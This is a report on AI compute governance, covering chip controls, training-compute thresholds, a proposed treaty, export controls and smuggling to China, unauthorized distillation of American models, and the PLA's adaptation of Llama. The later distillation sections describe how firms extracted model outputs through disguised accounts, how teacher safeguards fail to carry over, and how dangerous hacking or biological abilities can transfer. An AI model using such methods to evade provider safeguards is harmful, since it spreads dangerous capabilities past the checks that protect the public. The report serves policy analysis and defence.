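Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues drew the comparison in their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are much harder to withhold than chips.

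### Chips as centrifuges

A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it doesn't become part of the model it trains and can be used to train another. Chips do resemble uranium in that governments can count both.

| Enriching uranium | Training a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | Text and other data | Anyone can copy data |
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Chips also do a great deal of ordinary work |
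| Separative work, in SWU | Training compute, in FLOP | A given ability takes fewer FLOP each year |
| Enriched uranium | Trained weights | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |

Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about the same number of separative work units (SWU) in any centrifuge, and a better centrifuge only completes them faster. AI developers also benefit from faster chips, but better methods can reduce the number of operations they need.

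Model weights are a bigger problem for the analogy. As Sastry et al. concede, releasing weights has no obvious nuclear parallel, and controls on training can delay the first copy of a dangerous model but do little to prevent further copies.

### What outsiders can see and withhold

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons chips suit regulation. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes so much hardware and power. Chips are excludable, meaning a supplier can deny them to someone. Computing power is quantifiable. And a handful of companies control key steps in making the chips.

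AI data centers are easier to detect than uranium enrichment plants because their cooling equipment is visible from above, while a centrifuge plant has no comparable outward sign. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia mostly from satellite images. They counted the cooling units and used their type and size to work out how much heat the computers inside could give off. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. At other groups, colored smears in an image showed that the fans were turning.

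They then calculated from estimates of Huawei's chip sales that the site held about 105,000 of the company's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The usual unit for comparing computing power is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. They put Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. So a satellite can find the site but can't show what the chips are computing, and the estimate of the site's computing power spans a factor of about four.

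Even opponents of the nuclear comparison accept the evidence that the chip supply chain is concentrated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Pakistan did not depend on a comparable group of companies to obtain centrifuges.

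Sastry and his co-authors discuss several ways governments could use this position: an international chip registry, reports from cloud companies on large training runs, and hardware that would let several parties jointly block a risky run. They also warn that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control over AI, and they would exempt small-scale computing. That exemption could miss small specialized models that are dangerous, and they give military AI as an example.

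### The size of a training run

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a leading model, but we can roughly estimate the chip time and rental cost of different amounts. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, well below its maximum, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training compute | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Rent | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
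| 10²² FLOP | 3 | $14,000 | 18 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | $1.4 million | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | $14 million | 50 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million | 500 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | $1.4 billion | 5,000 years |

The rent covers one successful run, so a developer's real bill, with failed experiments, data and salaries, would be much higher.

At the same rate, all of Horinger could do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is equivalent to about 450,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, which could do 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. Real training runs are probably smaller, because companies also need chips for experiments and serving customers.

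### Thresholds and a proposed treaty

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Such thresholds suit regulators who can't yet tell which models are dangerous, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it.

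Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, propose using compute thresholds to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would maintain the halt until someone works out how to build such AI safely, which might take decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

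To enforce this, members would have to find the world's AI chips. They would use sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those facilities, because they would need to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one.

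As the table shows, sixteen H100s would need five years to reach the upper threshold, so the chip limit supports the ban quite well. But they would pass the lower threshold in 18 days, so a small laboratory could carry out a run that legally needed approval, and chip tracking alone wouldn't reveal it. Somebody could also link small clusters in several buildings, though slow connections would waste some of their capacity.

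The upper threshold is also low enough to cover many ordinary organizations, since a university or a small company could afford a run that costs $1.4 million in rent. Safeguards on enrichment never had to cover so many legitimate users.

### Lessons from nuclear inspectors

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether governments could check compliance with rules on large-scale training. He looks at nuclear agreements on the spread of weapons, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. In each case, the strongest widely adopted verification system has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors failed, such as early IAEA safeguards in Iraq.

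He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Engineers would first have to develop a way for inspectors to verify what a chip has done without reading a company's secrets. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early and expand it later, as they did with nuclear inspections, which began with research reactors. He roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspecting data centers would be no higher than those of nuclear safeguards.

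The record of "no known major failure" is a little weaker than it sounds, because it can't include violations that nobody has discovered, and because the strongest safeguards apply only where a state accepts them, as Iran no longer does. Baker also reasons that states could accept disclosing the locations of their data centers, because nearly all of them disclose their nuclear energy facilities. Since the bombing of Iran, a government might be more reluctant to share such a list. Baker expects states to accept less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while they regard AI security as a lower priority.

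### When the same ability takes less compute

Nuclear inspectors have used the same 25 kg threshold for decades, but a FLOP threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, after four years developers need only 1/3⁴, or 1/81, as much compute to get the same result. A model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would then take about 1.2 × 10²³.

A newer estimate of the rate is slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in various combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better model designs 3.7 times. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them:

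12.0 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times in six years

44^(1/6) ≈ 1.9 times a year

10²⁵ ÷ 1.88⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²³ FLOP after four years

(The last line uses 1.88, the rate before rounding.)

| For a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today | If efficiency triples each year | At 1.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed after four years | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| H100s needed then, for a 90-day run | 40 | 260 |
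| Time until it takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Time until it takes less than 10²² FLOP | 6.3 years | 11 years |

Even on the slower estimate, a model that now takes 3,200 chips three months to train could be trained four years from now in the same time with fewer than 300 of the same chips. Better chips would reduce the number further, and a smaller shipment would be much easier to smuggle.

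The figure of 1.9 could be too high or too low. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of 10²⁵, and they suspect that careful data selection helps large models less than small ones. But they tested only public methods, while the leading companies have their own, and left out everything after pretraining.

Baker suggests that governments should lower compute thresholds as efficiency improves, so that the thresholds continue to cover the same risks. This works in principle, but each reduction brings in more developers. Eventually the threshold reaches an amount of compute that a hobbyist can afford, and chips are no longer a chokepoint for the ability it was meant to cover.

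Scher and his co-authors accept that models could still become more capable through better algorithms if training runs were capped, so their treaty also restricts research. Members would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and his co-authors think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in monitored training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

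Compute limits couldn't do this job, because at the rate assumed above, each of Patel and Han's largest runs would take a single H100 only about seven hours. Improvements to data would be especially hard to police, because filtering web pages looks like ordinary software work and anyone can download the resulting dataset.

The research ban also departs sharply from the nuclear approach. Governments controlled fissile material so that they would not have to restrict physics textbooks. If an AI treaty has to control knowledge as well as hardware, that implies chips are only a temporary chokepoint.

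### Has pretraining sped up?

In November 2026 OpenAI published unusually direct evidence about pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's internal figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks developers should use this measure to set shared limits.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures with a colleague at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (a standard measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token) fell by 2% a year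 before the change and 14% a year after it.

Loss figures alone can't show whether the change came from better methods or from OpenAI using much more compute. If it came from better methods, the efficiency estimates above are too low and thresholds will go out of date sooner. If it came from more compute, chips matter as much as ever.

A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was working through a backlog. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum comment, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, using accumulated research and computing capacity. This fits the timing, since OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. If the comment is right, the slope since February shouldn't continue. That seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, because the data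 come from one company and cover less than a year after the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement.

A limit on loss would solve one problem with FLOP thresholds, because it would apply to what a model can do after pretraining, however efficiently the developer trained it. But outsiders can't measure loss from satellite images or sales records, so they would have to rely on the developer or gain access to the model. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which split text into tokens differently and train on different data.

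### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks such as math problems, and training reinforces whatever led to good results. Developers can also use more computation at run time by letting the model reason at length before it answers.

Reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning have both become much more important. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress in that time came from later stages. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on several measures of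 capability at about the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning, though one index showed no acceleration.

A limit on pretraining alone would therefore leave a large gap. Kaplan (2026) makes this point about Pachocki's proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and he broadly supports using loss to help pace development. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

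Reinforcement learning still takes chips, however. One forum user, quoted in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that xAI used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for Grok 4, its 2025 model. If that is roughly right, reinforcement learning would have nearly doubled total training compute, and chip controls could still reach the added compute. The treaty proposal counts total training FLOP, so it would cover both stages.

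A training threshold doesn't count run-time computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a hypothetical model that uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer that takes 500,000 tokens of reasoning then uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP. A company that produces a million such answers a day uses about 10²³ FLOP a day, and in 100 days it uses about 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as a large training run.

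This partly helps chip controls, because someone who has copied the weights still needs a lot of chips to run the model at the company's scale. But a single answer would keep one H100 busy for only about four minutes, so the controls would hardly hinder a small group that needs a few good answers about a weapon.

Reinforcement learning also makes an inspector's job harder. Much of its computation consists of the model generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers, and the treaty depends on telling the two apart. The cost of building a leading model has spread beyond pretraining, but most of it still goes to the same chips. Large-scale computing in general is therefore now a better candidate than pretraining for AI's counterpart to enrichment.

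### China, export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the main practical test of the chokepoint argument for AI, although American officials intended them to preserve a lead over a rival rather than to keep a weapon from everyone.

China's production does seem to lag badly. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by their performance and find that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls limit Huawei's most important ways of catching up. A longer Epoch AI analysis of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten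 times its domestic supply, it would close the memory gap but still produce only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power.

Buying or renting finished chips is a more promising way to get around the controls. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, though the quantities are uncertain. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) also lists renting chips in data centers just outside China and using the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. The US government and the American companies moved against all of these in November 2026.

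Renting may be the largest of the hardware routes. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, gives a figure of 1 million H100-equivalents for China's remote access to foreign chips in 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by March 2026, or roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents. A rule that stops chips at the border achieves little if users can rent chips abroad and use them remotely. Uranium enrichment has no real counterpart, because a customer who rents foreign centrifuges still has to import the uranium.

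Governments can also relax the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s, a more powerful version of the H100, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may grow to as much as nine months, and Parekh puts the earlier gap at three to six. If chip production determined everything, a 25-fold difference would imply a much longer gap. With efficiency improving 1.9 times a year, a developer with 25 times less compute would need about five years to match what the leader can train today. Smuggled chips, rented chips and copying must each explain part of the difference. The production figures also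 exaggerate the gap between individual developers, because Nvidia's output is spread across many companies and countries. Still, a control that reduces production this much but delays models by only months looks much leakier than its supporters would like.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

AI Frontiers argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three ways that make nonproliferation the wrong model.

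AI is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy, so controls on it would cost the economy far more than nuclear controls do and meet much wider opposition. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in international politics is in weapons. A high compute threshold can exempt most AI users from controls, but only while dangerous abilities need far more compute than ordinary ones.

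AI lacks an input that can be withheld as effectively as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them through, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. The evidence from China only partly supports this argument. Some chips have gotten past the controls, but Huawei hasn't come close to replacing Nvidia, and the few companies at the top of the supply chain haven't been displaced.

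AI and nuclear weapons also differ in strategic value. Even one outdated nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A country whose models are nine months behind still gets most of the benefits. If somewhat older open-weight models are good enough for business, crime and most military work, there is little point in restricting access to the most advanced ones. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but calls the idea unproven.

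Gradual value also supports the case for controls in one way. A nonproliferation policy that only delays a bomb by nine months has failed almost completely once the bomb exists. If AI's value or danger grows gradually, a nine-month delay keeps a rival at a lower level throughout, which is useful even if the rival never stops advancing.

The usual reply is that controls gain time. AI Frontiers agrees that export controls create a "window of time" and asks what governments intend to do with it. The window may be short. Scher et al. estimate that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

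How much the delay from chip controls is worth depends on the danger governments have in mind. If they want to keep a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, from everyone who might misuse it, the controls work only until efficiency gains make that ability achievable with the chips people can get. Supporters must then assume that defenses, such as better screening of DNA orders, can be ready by that time, and that nobody will publish or steal capable weights sooner. If governments want to stay ahead of a rival, efficiency gains are less of a threat, because the country with more chips can use them too. Supporters must then assume that the leader's extra computing power will keep producing an advantage that matters. Critics must assume that older models are good enough for the important uses, or that smuggling, renting and copying will keep the gap too small to exploit.

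## Distillation as a way to save on pretraining

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with far fewer chips, and American officials attribute much of this to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distill a rival's model without permission.

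### How a model learns from another's answers

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, throws out the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For each token in a stored answer, the training program looks up the probability q that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and calculates a penalty:

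penalty = −ln q

A student gets a penalty of 2.30 if it gave the teacher's token a 10% chance, and 0.11 if it gave it a 90% chance. Training changes the student's weights to lower the average penalty, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Pretraining uses the same penalty on far more text.

Authorized distillation, such as a company distilling its own model, can use the teacher's internal probabilities as well as its text, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Outsiders usually get only the text. With the probabilities, the student can also learn when the teacher rated a second word almost as likely as the one it wrote.

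The most useful text is the teacher's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. The student learns more from a worked solution to a math problem than from a bare answer, because the solution shows a method it can use on the next problem. Reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. A developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts at them.

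### What distillation saves

The student's developer doesn't have to discover how to make a model reason or use tools well, or pay experts to write worked examples. But it still needs engineers. It also needs a base model that already knows language, facts and code, because the teacher's answers are too few to teach all of that.

Suppose a developer collects 23 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 115 billion tokens. Its model uses 10¹¹ parameters for each token and has been through pretraining on 15 trillion tokens. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives:

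Pretraining: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Distillation: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.15 × 10¹¹ ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

At $2 an hour for an H100, as before, the pretraining costs about $12.5 million in rent and the distillation just under $100,000. If the teacher's owner charges $10 per million tokens, the answers cost another $1.15 million. Distillation is therefore cheap compared with pretraining, but the student still has to be pretrained first. Distillation saves on pretraining only indirectly, because a student with a good teacher can reach a given level of performance from a smaller or less thoroughly trained base model.

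FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a bill against distillation, goes too far when it describes China as distilling American models "instead of training its own". By contrast, Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that extraction at scale takes advanced chips, so distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. That argument is right about the base model and reinforcement learning, but less convincing about the copying itself, which in this example would take 1,000 H100s two days.

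### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies mostly used intermediaries and accounts that hid who was making the requests.

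The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. A big campaign shows that a company badly wanted the answers, but it doesn't show how much its models gained from them.

Some details look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on material it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release that January. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to use.

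They have a better point about DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

### What the laboratories counted

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which reported on three companies in February and seven in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company.

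| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave no count for it.

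Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these numbers, and Anthropic has a stake in them because it sells the model and supports export controls. The numbers are also not counts of training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own, and Moonshot saved at least part of this traffic for training. Most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

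Even if Alibaba had trained on all 151 million exchanges, at 5,000 tokens each, that would be about 755 billion tokens. This is less than a quarter of the text used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model in the European Commission's example, so Alibaba's models must have learned mostly from other data.

OpenAI has made similar accusations but given fewer figures. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek was still trying to distill leading American models, and that most such activity came from China. In September, OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

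### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16, 2026. K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by SCSP, a Washington policy group. On July 22, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The September advisory repeated the accusation.

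Anthropic's September report offers less support than one might expect for the claim that Moonshot's K3 is a copy of Fable. Its account of Moonshot mentions only Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. In the report, the company that targeted Fable is Z.ai, which gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards got in the way. Moonshot may still have copied Fable, since the government may have evidence it hasn't published. But the public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude is much stronger than the evidence that K3 is a copy of Fable.

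Some evidence comes from outside the companies and the government. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, eight researchers from seven institutions found signs that Moonshot and Z.ai (with its GLM-5.2) may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that users also saw an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes call itself Claude. That is weak evidence, since a model can pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the web.

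Most of the replies to the accusations have come from the Chinese government. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27, the commerce ministry said the accusations lacked evidence. It pointed to the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, presumably meaning that there was no time to copy. But copying can be quick. During its campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release, and fine-tuning on the answers can take only days.

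The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the September advisory, it called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common practice and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a state newspaper.

### How much of China's progress it explains

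The policy analyst Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that distillation explains less of China's AI progress than Washington believes. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents to the company's own engineers. He thinks stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

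The timing partly supports him. SCSP reads Epoch AI's index as showing that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Nearly all of that change came before or around late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, during the campaigns. These are rough readings from a chart, and Chinese companies may have been distilling earlier than anyone has reported. As SCSP acknowledges, benchmark scores can't be used to tell whether progress was homegrown or copied.

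Measuring distillation's contribution properly would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's answers. Anthropic has done research of this general kind on its own models and found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gave no figure. Distillation can clearly help a lot with particular skills, but how much it contributed to K3 or any other Chinese model is unknown.

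Better evidence may emerge as copying gets harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of stronger safeguards against distillation, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source said that Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that new limits on renting American chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely.

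These accounts come from a few anonymous people, but they suggest that the companies depend on distillation and that losing chips would hurt them more than losing distillation. Z.ai also released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size because of a new design. If so, its engineers are contributing a good deal themselves.

### A route past chips and weights

Chip controls make it harder to train a strong model, and securing the weights makes it harder to steal one. Even when both work, the company still sells the model's answers, which buyers can use to reproduce part of the capability it spent so much to develop. Nuclear power doesn't have this problem, because customers who buy a reactor's electricity don't get any plutonium.

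Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, so a provider can't prevent this just by refusing questions about pathogens. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. If the student's developer then publishes its weights, as Moonshot did with K3, anyone can download the model with whatever abilities it learned.

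The need for a good base model limits who can use this route, although open-weight models increasingly supply one for free.

### Sanctions, bills and provider defenses

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on April 15. It would have the government assess attempts to extract American models, publish a list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on April 22, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Washington think tank IAPS. It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

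Two smaller bipartisan proposals aim to help defend against distillation campaigns. One, introduced in July, would let AI companies share more information about them (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). The other, from October, would have a federal standards agency write guidance on countering them (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

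The executive branch could act without a new law, but it has mostly issued threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions in July. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

Any penalty has to distinguish theft from normal practice. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter in July defending distillation as an essential technique, and Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, which is why American companies have lobbied rather than sued. Fedasiuk would punish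 large-scale fraud, such as the use of false accounts, but not distillation itself. That seems the most workable line, because investigators can more easily prove that an account was fake than what a model learned from it.

So far, only the providers' own defenses have had a visible effect. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts, blocks suspicious requests, checks some users' identities and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, which would give honest customers worse answers whenever a provider suspects them by mistake.

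These defenses work only as well as those of the weakest provider with a comparable model. When Z.ai gave up on Fable, it switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A provider can protect a model better by not selling it to the public. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, but a company that depends on selling access can't withhold all its best models.

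## Open-weight models adapted for military use

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back from the people who download them, some of whom work for armies. If it only sold access to the model, it could close suspicious accounts.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, an assistant meant to process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). That November, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that the researchers had built ChatBIT on Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes.

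ChatBIT's base model had 13 billion parameters. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when only the first Llama existed. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* identifies it as Llama-13B, which fits the date better. Either way, the model was small and fairly old by the time ChatBIT appeared.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They claimed that ChatBIT, the result, beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. They didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT, so the claim is almost no evidence of what ChatBIT could do.

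Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in ordinary training. She was right that so little data can't turn a weak model into a strong one, but the Chinese researchers only had to adapt Meta's model to military subjects. Its ability to read, summarize and answer questions came from Meta's pretraining. If each record had 500 tokens, the whole set would come to 50 million tokens, about one twenty-thousandth of what Meta had used to pretrain the first Llama-13B, and the extra training would take a single H100 under three hours.

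Meta's terms banned military use, and a company official told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized. The Chinese researchers could use the model without permission because its weights were already public, which, as Pomfret and Pang noted, left Meta few ways to enforce the ban. On November 4, three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced an exception for American defense and security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI, one of those contractors, announced a military version called Defense Llama the same day.

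There are other cases besides ChatBIT. Two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and another paper from 2024 described using Llama in police intelligence work. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA and China's defense industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence tasks.

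### DeepSeek and the PLA

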